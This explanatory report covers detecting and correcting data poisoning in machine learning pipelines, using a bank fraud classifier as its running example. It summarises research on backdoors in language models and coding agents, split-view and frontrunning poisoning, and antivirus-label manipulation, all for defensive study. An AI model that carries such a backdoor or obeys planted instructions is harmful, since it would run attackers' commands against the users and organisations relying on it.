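# Detecting and correcting poisoned data in industrial machine learning pipelines

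## How training data is poisoned, and where a pipeline could catch it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model misbehave. Models learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change enough of the right examples can change that behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware classifiers, image recognition systems and language models. As a case outside the laboratory, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was designed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements. The paper also cites a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning.

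A data pipeline collects, labels, cleans and stores data before training. An example poisoned at the start has to get through every later step to do any harm, so a defender has several chances to catch it.

### A fraud classifier from collection to release

A bank might block suspicious card payments with a classifier that it retrains every week on its customers' latest transactions. Retraining keeps the classifier current, but also gives an attacker a new chance each week to poison the training data. NIST describes the same weakness in detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the plant's signals drift, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a later attack.

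An outsider who has only an account can corrupt data at the collection stage. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive manipulation, in which someone leaves corrupted data on the web for collection software to pick up, from active manipulation, in which someone sends corrupted samples straight to whoever assembles the dataset. Card payments allow the active kind, since each one becomes a row of next week's training data. If the bank buys data, such as merchant records or lists of compromised cards, the supplier can corrupt that too. *AI Product Security* (2023), a primer for developers, rates the risk as higher where the developer has limited control over collection. The bank's main resource at this stage is provenance, the record of where each row came from and who changed it.

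The next stage is labeling, which in fraud detection happens some time after the payment. A payment is labeled fraudulent if a customer disputes it or an investigator confirms the fraud, and legitimate otherwise. An investigator, or a contractor doing the same job, can enter a false label directly. An outsider cannot, but a fraudulent payment will still be labeled legitimate if nobody detects it.

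Then the bank cleans the week's data. Scripts drop duplicates, fill in missing fields and remove impossible values. An insider with permission to edit those scripts could make them discard valid rows or keep bad ones. A detector is a method that scores or flags training examples, or whole models, as possibly poisoned. The cleaning stage is a convenient place to run one because the rows and their labels are together and no model has been trained on them yet.

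At the training stage, an attacker's options depend largely on where the model comes from. If the bank trains from scratch on its own machines, an attacker without inside access can work only through the data. Downloading a model adds a second route. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that downloading a model already trained on poisoned data has the same net effect as downloading that data and training on it. The poisoned model can be a checkpoint, a saved state from which training resumes. Cinà and colleagues add the case of a company that hands the whole training job to a third party. The company can check little beyond the finished model's accuracy on the company's own validation data.

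Before releasing the new model, the bank tests it on transactions held back from training. If these come from the same weekly stream as the training data, they may contain the same poison, and the model's wrong predictions will count as correct when they match the false labels. Testing on a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the bank has verified, avoids this problem, but it will not reveal behaviour that none of those examples trigger.

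Release is the last point at which someone can swap one model for another. One precaution is to periodically run a fixed set of examples through the model and raise an alarm if the answers change. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023), an early study of models that read sequences of transactions, describes an attempt to evade this check by building poisoned models whose answers on the fixed examples match the genuine model's.

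### What attackers want, and what they alter

NIST sorts poisoning attacks by goal. Availability attacks lower the model's overall accuracy until the bank can no longer rely on it. Targeted attacks aim to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. For example, the classifier might approve one account's payments and otherwise work as before. Backdoor attacks plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a signal chosen by the attacker. In payment data, the trigger might be an unusual combination of fields.

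Attacks also differ in what the attacker alters. Label flipping changes only the labels. Other attacks change the inputs, or both the inputs and the labels. BadNets, the first backdoor attack, changed both in 2017 by putting a small patch on some training images and relabeling them. In a clean-label attack, every altered example still has a label that looks correct, so asking a second person to reread the labels will not find the poisoned examples. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, like the bank's outsider, who controls payments but not labels.

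Availability attacks are the easiest to notice, because the damage usually shows in standard performance figures. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports an attack on an insurance fraud detector that reduced its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% and the share of fraudulent claims it caught from 88% to 47%. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, the attack flipped 5% of the labels. That would be a small share for label flipping, which according to NIST may need a large percentage of poisoned samples.

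The exact size of the drop is doubtful, though. The results also include F1-scores, which combine the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that were right. Together, the figures imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% after it, so the two measurements cannot have used the same test labels. A weekly accuracy check would probably catch even a much smaller drop, unless the test set is poisoned too.

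That check can miss a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in language models that act as agents, running commands on a user's computer. Their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

Ordinary errors make poisoning harder to identify. If a clerk mistypes an amount, or a customer disputes a payment she did make, the resulting row may look just like a poisoned one. Poisoning is deliberate, but no column records intent. In practice it also differs in pattern, because an attacker places alterations where they will have the most effect, while errors are not targeted. An adaptive attacker also designs the poison to evade a defence he already knows. Data can also look odd because of legitimate changes. *AI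 Product Security* recommends comparing the distribution of new data with what the developer expects, but acknowledges that the comparison may not distinguish natural drift from an attack. It can still prompt someone to investigate.

### Four measures

Suppose the bank runs a detector over 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are poisoned. The counts might come out like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
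|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. If it flags 80 of 100, its recall is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, so if it flags 99 of 9,900, the rate is 1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, in this case 80 of 179, or about 45%. Precision falls as poisoned examples get rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

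Attack success rate describes the finished model rather than the detector. It is how often the model does what the attacker wanted. If the bank retrains its model and tests it on 200 payments that carry the trigger, and the model approves 150 of them, the rate is 75%. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Hu and colleagues gave their agents 32 attempts at each prompt. Their strongest attack on the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 92.7% when they counted a prompt as a success if any attempt produced the malicious command, and 50.9% when they counted each attempt separately. Both figures are valid, but a reader who compares two studies has to check that they counted the same way.

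Correction is a separate step from flagging the 179 transactions. It means deleting, relabelling or rewriting suspect data, or repairing a model that has already learned from it. Goldblum and colleagues draw a similar line between defences that detect tampering and defences that deliver a model free of its effects. In the example, deleting every flagged row removes 99 honest transactions and leaves 20 poisoned ones in place. Whether 20 are enough to matter depends on how many poisoned examples an attack needs, and for backdoors the answer has shifted since 2025.

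### How many poisoned examples are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning in language models mostly assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be harder to poison, because the attacker would have to supply more poisoned data to reach the same percentage of a larger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

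The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount in separate runs, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50.

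One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a perplexity rise of more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller.

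Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But changing the learning rate, which sets how much the model adjusts at each training step, moved this threshold from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

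A plausible reason why the count matters so much is that clean examples do not contain the trigger. They give training no cause to weaken the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, however many of them there are. General damage works differently, since a false label competes with true labels on similar examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that kind of damage in language models. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and found that it roughly follows

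Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants that they fitted to each set of runs. Here the share governs the harm, and an attacker who wants to spoil a larger dataset to the same degree needs more poison.

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours, most of them harmless in themselves. The team chose gibberish and a change of language because they are easy to measure during training. They did not test whether their backdoors survived realistic safety training, but a small imitation of it removed much of the effect. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in a smaller open model. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for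 larger models or more complex behaviours.

Hu and colleagues later tested a backdoor that had to make an agent run an attacker's command and survive all of the agent's later training on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, it succeeded in 0% of cases at all three model sizes they tried. With 2,500, one version reached 1.4% in the largest model. These results rule out 250 as a general figure. They don't show whether the harder behaviour or the longer training process raised the requirement, because the experiments changed both at once and were single runs.

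The effect of poisoned data can depend on the clean data around it as well as on the number of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make a fixed set of poisoned examples stronger. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits that carried a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of some other digits. When they put the patch on test images of those other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as sevens. That figure rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits they had poisoned. They propose that when every example of a digit carries the patch, training cannot separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the digit, and that clean examples of the digit allow it to link the false label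 to the patch. In a language-model version of the experiment, they found that the effect still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

A bank that is unsure about one batch of transactions might train a trial model on that batch alone and check it for bad behaviour. Based on Clarke and colleagues' evidence, the model could pass this test even if the batch would create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the week's data.

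It also changes how the bank should read a detector's true-positive rate. If someone poisons 1,000 of a million transactions, a detector that catches 95% of them misses 50, which is close to the number that was enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. No one in these studies retrained a fraud model on payment data, so the bank cannot use them to set a safe threshold. For any defence, the bank can check how many poisoned examples get through as well as what percentage it stops. Researchers have proposed defences for every stage from collection to release. A company would need to know which stage a defence fits, and what evidence there is of its value there, before installing it.

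## Checks on sources and labels during collection

A company can reject some poisoned data before inspecting any examples by checking where the data came from, whether it has changed since then, and how much of it one party supplied. Most of these checks come from ordinary software security and take few resources to run, but none of them shows how the data would affect a model.

### Images that change after the maintainer has seen them

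Maintainers of many large image datasets publish only web addresses and captions, to save storage and avoid copyright trouble. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later, when an address may lead to a different image. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different versions of the same dataset. They concentrated on expired domain names, which anyone can register to control what the old addresses deliver.

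"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculates that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset it priced by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. An attacker might need far fewer. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a local copy and trained a model on it, the attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

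A dataset maintainer can guard against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte does. The user's download software recomputes each hash and discards any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack if the maintainer's own copy was clean, but a maintainer who computes the hashes only on release day could hash images that an attacker has already replaced. COYO-700M, a captioned-image dataset, took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

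Checking images against exact hashes discards usable data, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues measured how often images change by comparing LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with their own later downloads. They compared embeddings, which are numerical summaries computed by an image model, and counted an image as modified if the similarity fell below 0.99, where 1 means identical. They counted 175 million modified images by April 2022, about 43% of the dataset, and 183 million by August. Exact hashes would have rejected all of these and probably more, since a light re-encoding changes an image's bytes but barely changes its embedding. If images had been changing steadily, the count should have risen by far more than 8 million between April and August, so some of the modifications counted by April may come from differences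 between the maintainers' image processing and the team's.

A perceptual hash stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks the same, so checking it rejects fewer harmlessly altered images than checking a cryptographic hash does. The COYO-700M dataset includes a perceptual hash for each image. But an attacker can design an altered image that keeps the old perceptual hash, so the check is better at tolerating accidental changes than at stopping attacks.

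A company can instead store a dated snapshot of the data itself, so that later changes to web pages don't affect its copy. If it discovers an attack, it can go back to a version from before the attack. However, snapshots can require a lot of storage (the images behind LAION-5B, a larger dataset in the same family, take up several hundred terabytes), and the company takes on the copyright and privacy problems that led maintainers to publish lists instead.

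Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but a snapshot that captures the page before they do preserves the vandalism permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that the official snapshots covered the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict when each article would be captured. The outsider could then time an edit to precede the capture, which they called frontrunning.

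"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two ways to keep malicious edits out of Wikipedia snapshots. The first is to process the articles in random order. A snapshot takes nearly a day, so if it could reach an article at any time in 24 hours, a bad edit that survives for five minutes has about one chance in 290 of being included. The second is to hold new edits back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. This makes the data slightly stale and works only if a moderator notices the edit. The bank from the previous section could also hold each week's payments back for a month or two. Customers would have time to dispute the fraudulent ones, but the classifier would learn about new kinds of fraud later.

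Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and notified Wikipedia. They also wrote patches so that the most popular download tool could check hashes. They report that six of the ten datasets now follow their recommended implementation of integrity checks, but they list cryptographic hashes of the images for only two, FaceScrub and PubFig. Both are older collections of faces, and nearly all the third-party tools for downloading them ignored the hashes. LAION-5B's maintainers published hashes of the addresses and captions, which leaves the images unprotected. Three further datasets that appeared after the paper first circulated have no cryptographic hashes.

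A hash protects data only if the recipient checks the data against it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that security researchers disclosed in September 2026 in four AI coding agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. The agents requested each plugin by the hash of a reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched that hash. A company can test its own pipeline for this fault in an afternoon by altering one file and seeing whether the download job rejects it.

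### Signed hand-offs

If a supplier sends a dataset and its hash by the same route, anyone who can replace one can replace both. A digital signature lets the company detect such a replacement. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. When the labeling contractor, the cleaning team and the storage team each sign what they pass on, the signatures form a provenance record that shows an investigator who held the data when it changed. This protects against anyone who alters files in transit or in storage between two stages. Signing and checking take little computation, but each party must guard its keys and sign again after every legitimate edit, including the routine ones that cleaning scripts make.

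A valid signature proves only that someone with the key approved the file. StepSecurity, a software security company, describes an attacker who used a compromised publishing token to bypass a project's normal release process and upload a package straight to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Similarly, an attacker with a stolen signing key could sign poisoned data, and a dishonest supplier could do so with his own key. A company can also sign poisoned data unknowingly, even if it recorded the data itself. For example, if it trains on recorded sessions of an AI agent browsing the web, a page with hidden instructions may have steered the agent, and the recording will still be authentic. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, concludes that hashes, signatures and lineage records improve transparency but do not establish on their own that a system behaves safely.

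This limit matters most for data that a company accepts from strangers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account from November, describes how attackers can use poisoned datasets and model checkpoints to hijack coding agents and run commands through them. It covers post-training, the stage after general training in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and use tools. Post-training datasets are often small enough for a company to store a reviewed copy and refuse automatic updates, which avoids most of the drawbacks of exact hashes. The same rule should cover downloaded checkpoints.

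### Limits on contributors, and second sources

A cap on how much data the company accepts from each contributor restrains attackers who are authorized to contribute, at least if the attack needs a large amount of data. Hashes and signatures do not restrain them. Carlini and colleagues based their $60 estimate on buying the domains with the most images per dollar. If a curator accepted at most ten images from any domain, an attacker who wanted 1,000 images in the dataset would need 100 domains and could no longer save money by choosing domains with many images.

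The cap on each source's contribution should be a number of documents rather than a percentage of the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor however large the dataset was, while a cap of 0.01% would allow 100,000 documents from one source in a dataset of a billion. A cap can also make a certificate more useful. A certificate proves that a prediction will hold if an attacker alters no more than a stated number of training examples, and a cap can help keep the attacker within that limit.

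Limiting how many rows each source can contribute also removes honest data. If a supermarket chain accounts for a fifth of the bank's card payments, a cap per merchant discards most of its rows, and the training data then misrepresents ordinary shopping. The bank could keep all the rows and give each less weight in training, but the distortion remains. An attacker can also evade a cap by creating more identities. Caps therefore protect better at a bank, where opening an account requires identification, than in a web comment section, where anyone can create a new name for free and some comments get past the filters that curators run later.

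Another check is to require a second source. The bank might accept a merchant's details only if two suppliers list them, or a curator might accept a caption only if it accompanies the same picture on several websites. An attacker who controls only one source then cannot get poisoned data accepted. However, the bank loses any details that only one supplier has, and those may be the reason it pays that supplier. The method also cannot check the payments themselves, because each happens once and the bank holds the only record.

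The sources also have to be independent. Websites copy one another, and data suppliers buy from the same wholesalers, so ten matching records may all come from one original. Separate organisations can also share a weakness without copying, as happened in a study of malware labels.

### When 13 antivirus engines agree on a false label

Developers of malware detectors need labels for huge numbers of files, and few can afford to have analysts examine each one. They take the labels from antivirus products, often through VirusTotal, a service that scans a submitted file with many antivirus engines and reports their verdicts. The public can submit files, which may end up in training data.

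*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a difference between the antivirus engines that supply labels and the machine learning detectors that train on them. The engines still rely heavily on specific byte patterns, while a detector usually judges a file by features that summarize much larger parts of it. A tiny edit can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing how the file looks to the detector. If the detector trains on an edited piece of malware labeled "benign", it learns to pass the original. The attack can also make a harmless program look malicious to the engines, so that detectors will later block it.

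The team first attacked 13 engines one at a time. Edits to malware changed the verdict to benign in 90.96% of cases on average. They also found patterns that made ten of the engines label harmless programs malicious, with an average success rate of 85.96%. They then simulated a service that combines the engines. They put the edits for different engines into the same file, and did this for 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs, producing versions for which every label they tested was wrong. They added these versions and slight variants to the training data of eight detectors, which then misclassified 92.08% of the 60 original files on average.

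The single-engine results measure false labels, while the 92.08% measures mistakes by trained detectors, so the comparison does not show that 13 engines are worse than one. But the engines' agreement gave the detectors very little protection. Agreement among 13 engines is much weaker evidence than it seems if they look for similar things and the attacker can consult them all before submitting anything.

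On the real VirusTotal, enough engines flagged harmless files with the added patterns to pass the thresholds that dataset builders commonly use to call a file malicious. The service held up better against attempts to make malware look harmless. Edits to malware substantially reduced the number of engines that flagged it, but Yang and colleagues describe this only as a potential risk. Their poisoning budget was 0.06% of the training data per target, so attacking all 60 targets in one dataset would take about 3.6%. The small budget helps an attacker with a single target, because an analyst who rechecked 1,000 files at random would expect to find fewer than one poisoned file.

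A method with different blind spots would give a better second opinion, such as running the file in isolation to watch what it does, or asking an analyst. Both are slow, so a developer might reserve them for files that look almost identical to others with the opposite label. Yang and colleagues tested six existing defences against poisoning, and the attack still had an 82.14% success rate against the strongest one.

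### Judging a batch by its effect

A company that cannot trust a source or its labels can still test whether the data makes the model worse. Blaine Nelson and colleagues proposed such a test for spam filters in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) and called it Reject on Negative Impact. To judge a new email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from a pool the filter already had. They trained the filter once on the 20 and once on the 20 plus the new email, then compared the errors on the 50. They did this for five random draws, averaged the change, and rejected the email if it clearly raised the number of errors.

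"Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter" describes a defense that trains a filter with and without each new email, and rejects the email if adding it makes the filter much less accurate on 50 labeled messages. The defense caught every email in an attack that used messages full of dictionary words to teach the filter to block ordinary mail, and it rejected no normal spam. It failed against emails designed to make the filter block one particular future message, because that message was not among the 50.

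Testing every example separately is impractical for most models, and one poisoned row among thousands may have no measurable effect. Nathalie Baracaldo and colleagues used provenance to test larger groups in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). The defender first picks a provenance feature, such as the device or supplier that each row came from, and groups the data by it. For each group, the defender trains one model with that group's data and another without it, and runs both on a trusted set. If the model does better without the group, the defender discards the whole group. For a trusted set V, a group G and the remaining training data T, the quantity that matters is

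impact(G) = accuracy on V after training on T and G − accuracy on V after training on T alone

and a clearly negative value leads to rejection. This would suit a bank with one bad supplier. It stops label flipping and other damage that shows up in general accuracy, and it can add up harm that is too slight to see in any single row. The loss is that one corrupted device or supplier takes all its honest rows with it. The grouping also has to match the attacker's access. If he feeds the same poison through two suppliers, removing either one leaves the other's copy in the training data, and accuracy may barely improve.

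A backdoor can pass both tests. Unless V contains the trigger, the impact is close to zero however many poisoned rows G contains. It can even be positive, because the supplier's clean rows may improve the model. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that an attacker has good reason to preserve accuracy, since a model that performs well is more likely to be deployed.

The antivirus attack needed no trigger and was nearly as hard to notice. The detectors' F1-score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average. A drop of that size in accuracy would mean three extra mistakes on a trusted set of 2,000 files, and two training runs on identical data can differ by as much. A larger trusted set would reduce the uncertainty, but someone has to verify every example in it. Lukas and Kerschbaum think it is realistic to assume that a small trusted set is available,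 because some sources restrict who can post, but they accept that it will be too small to train an accurate model on its own.

Testing suppliers this way also takes a lot of computing time. Suppose the bank buys data from 40 suppliers and needs three hours to train its classifier. Testing every supplier takes 41 training runs, one with all the data and one without each supplier. That is 123 of the 168 hours in a week. Repeating each run three times to average out chance differences takes 369 hours, more than one machine can complete in a week. For a large language model, even 41 runs would be infeasible.

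Training a smaller model on a sample, as Nelson and colleagues did with their 20 emails, would take less computation, but Clarke and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on small trials.

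## What ordinary data cleaning removes

Companies clean training data mainly to remove accidental errors, but this also removes some poisoned data. The more closely the poison resembles accidental errors, the more of it cleaning removes. Common tools find most randomly flipped labels, but a poisoned example with ordinary values and a correct label gives them little to detect.

### Schema and drift checks

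TensorFlow Data Validation, a Google tool, checks data that arrives in batches. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The tool builds a schema that summarizes each column's statistics in earlier batches. It compares every new batch with the schema, alerts the user to anomalies and suggests fixes. The user then decides whether to correct the data or update the schema. Amazon's Deequ instead starts from rules written by an engineer, for example that amounts must be positive and that at most 1% of merchant codes may be missing, and turns them into automatic tests.

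At the bank, either tool would catch clumsy poison, such as payments with merchant codes that don't exist. A drift check, which compares a batch's statistics with those of earlier batches, would also catch large numbers of false labels. Suppose 1% of a million weekly payments are fraudulent. If an attacker flipped 5% of all labels at random, the recorded fraud rate would jump to 5.9%. But if the attacker instead got 250 fraudulent payments recorded as legitimate, the rate would fall only to 0.975%, which is probably a smaller change than the usual variation from week to week.

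*Picket* (Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas, 2020) notes that tools of this kind rely on the user's rules and on simple statistics of whole batches. A backdoor trigger made from an unusual combination of permitted values breaks no rule about any single column, and a few hundred such rows barely change the statistics. Poisoned data can also alter the schema, which is derived from earlier batches. An attacker who slowly increases the share of poisoned rows shifts the standard for the next batch, and so does an analyst who approves an alert too readily.

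### Outliers and duplicates

Outlier removal deletes the rows that differ most from the rest. Liu and colleagues tested two common methods on tables in which 20% of the rows were poison meant to lower a model's accuracy. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a row as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the others. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. The isolation forest worked well on a dataset of wine measurements and poorly on a dataset of possible pulsars, while the one-class SVM did the opposite.

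The team then deleted the 20% of rows that each method scored as most unusual and trained models on the rest. On the wine data, a small neural network reached 67.2% accuracy with the poison left in, 68.9% after the one-class SVM and 72.1% after the isolation forest. With clean data it reached 73.7%. Both methods helped, but a company without known poisoned data to test on could not tell which one worked better on its data.

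Outlier removal is unreliable against poisoned data because effective poison tends to be concentrated in a few places and to look normal. Liu and colleagues trained a model to fill in a hidden field from the other fields in a row. Early in training, it made large errors on rows with accidental mistakes and unusually small errors on poisoned rows, which resemble one another and are quick to learn. Their method therefore removes rows with very large or very small errors, while ordinary outlier removal takes only the odd-looking ones.

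In fraud detection, deleting outliers can also remove the examples that the classifier needs, because fraudulent payments are often unusual. Whang and colleagues cite experiments in which general data cleaning did not reliably improve a model's accuracy and sometimes reduced it. They also cite a study of defences against poisoning, many of which rely on finding outliers. The study found none of these defences adequate against carefully designed attacks.

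Removing duplicates helps if an attacker submits the same example many times. However, two card payments rarely match in every field, and an attacker who writes text can vary the wording.

### How confident learning finds wrong labels

Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as Cleanlab, a free software package.

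The user first divides the data into parts, usually about four. For each part, the user trains a model on all the others, then uses it to predict the probability of every class for each example in the part left out, whose labels the model could not have memorised.

Next, the method sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability of j among the examples labeled j:

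tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) · Σ pⱼ(x), summed over the nⱼ examples x that carry the label j

An example counts as a likely member of class j if pⱼ(x) is at least tⱼ. If it reaches several thresholds, it goes to the class with the highest probability, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count. Here is how that might look for eight of the bank's payments:

| Payment | Label | Probability legitimate | Probability fraudulent | Likely class |
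|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | legitimate | 0.95 | 0.05 | legitimate |
| B | legitimate | 0.90 | 0.10 | legitimate |
| C | legitimate | 0.85 | 0.15 | legitimate |
| D | legitimate | 0.20 | 0.80 | fraudulent |
| E | legitimate | 0.60 | 0.40 | not counted |
| F | fraudulent | 0.15 | 0.85 | fraudulent |
| G | fraudulent | 0.30 | 0.70 | fraudulent |
| H | fraudulent | 0.75 | 0.25 | legitimate |

The threshold for "legitimate" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.60, which is 0.70. The threshold for "fraudulent" is the average of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.25, which is 0.60. Payment E reaches neither. The other seven give these counts:

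| | Likely legitimate | Likely fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled legitimate | 3 | 1 |
| Labeled fraudulent | 1 | 2 |

Payments D and H are the likely errors, because their labels differ from their likely classes. To estimate the number of errors in the whole dataset, the method scales each row of counts to add up to the number of examples with that label. Five payments have the label "legitimate" but only four were counted, so the first row becomes 3.75 and 1.25. The second row already adds up to three, so it doesn't change. The method therefore estimates that 2.25 of the eight labels, or 28%, are wrong.

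The user can delete D and H directly, or delete the estimated number of examples from each class, starting with those whose own label has the lowest probability. After rounding, both approaches remove the same two payments here.

Separate thresholds for each class are useful when one class is rare. A model trained on few frauds might never give a payment a fraud probability above 0.4, and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would then miss every fraud labeled "legitimate". Confident learning sets a lower threshold for fraud when the model's predicted fraud probabilities are lower.

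### Random flips, chosen flips and correct labels

A randomly flipped example still resembles many correctly labeled ones, so a model that has not seen it will usually predict its true class. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, flipped 5% of the labels in three image datasets at random and ran Cleanlab with a lightweight model:

| Dataset | Recall | Precision |
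|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 93.7% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-100 (larger photos, 100 classes) | 83.4% | 25.4% |

Recall was high on every dataset, but precision fell sharply on the harder ones. On ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 training images, these rates mean Cleanlab found about 5,400 of 6,500 wrong labels and also flagged about 16,000 correct ones.

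Confident learning flags examples even when nobody has altered the data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that it flagged 4.6% of CIFAR-100, another set of small photos, with no errors added. A flag also doesn't show whether an example was poisoned or mislabeled by accident. The method takes a moderate amount of computing time, mostly for the extra training runs. The bank's training runs take three hours each, so four runs on three-quarters of the data would take roughly nine hours.

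Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. This describes honest mistakes reasonably well, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. An attacker can violate the assumption by choosing which leopard images to mislabel.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested Cleanlab against an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The attack selects the label changes that best teach the model to respond to a trigger. With 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels changed, the trained model classified 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer. In a second version of the attack, the model classified 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats. Dey and Islam deleted the images that Cleanlab ranked as most suspicious, nearly twice as many as the attacker had relabeled, and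 trained new models. The attack success rate fell to 51.3% for trucks and 67.3% for dogs.

These results are poor even though the ranking scored well on a standard measure. In the dog experiment, a randomly chosen poisoned image ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 95.9% of the time. But there were 48,500 clean images, so on average about 2,000 of them ranked above each poisoned one and used up much of the deletion budget. Dey and Islam had also given Cleanlab an advantage, since its predictions used features from an image model trained without the false labels.

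The bank could face a simpler version of this problem. If nobody detects a fraudster's hundreds of similar payments, they are wrongly labeled "legitimate". Each of the four models trains on most of these payments and may learn to predict "legitimate" for the rest. Confident learning would then find no disagreement between the predictions and the labels, so it would not flag the payments.

A clean-label attack contains no wrong labels for the method to find. Suppose an attacker makes genuine purchases that share an odd combination of fields, intending to use the same combination later for fraud. The payments are legitimate and labelled as legitimate, and the model predicts the same label, so they count towards the correct labels in the table. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that process images and text, notes that cleaning based on inconsistent labels is less effective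 against such attacks. The method might still flag an altered image if the change makes it look like another class to the model, but the method does not search for such changes.

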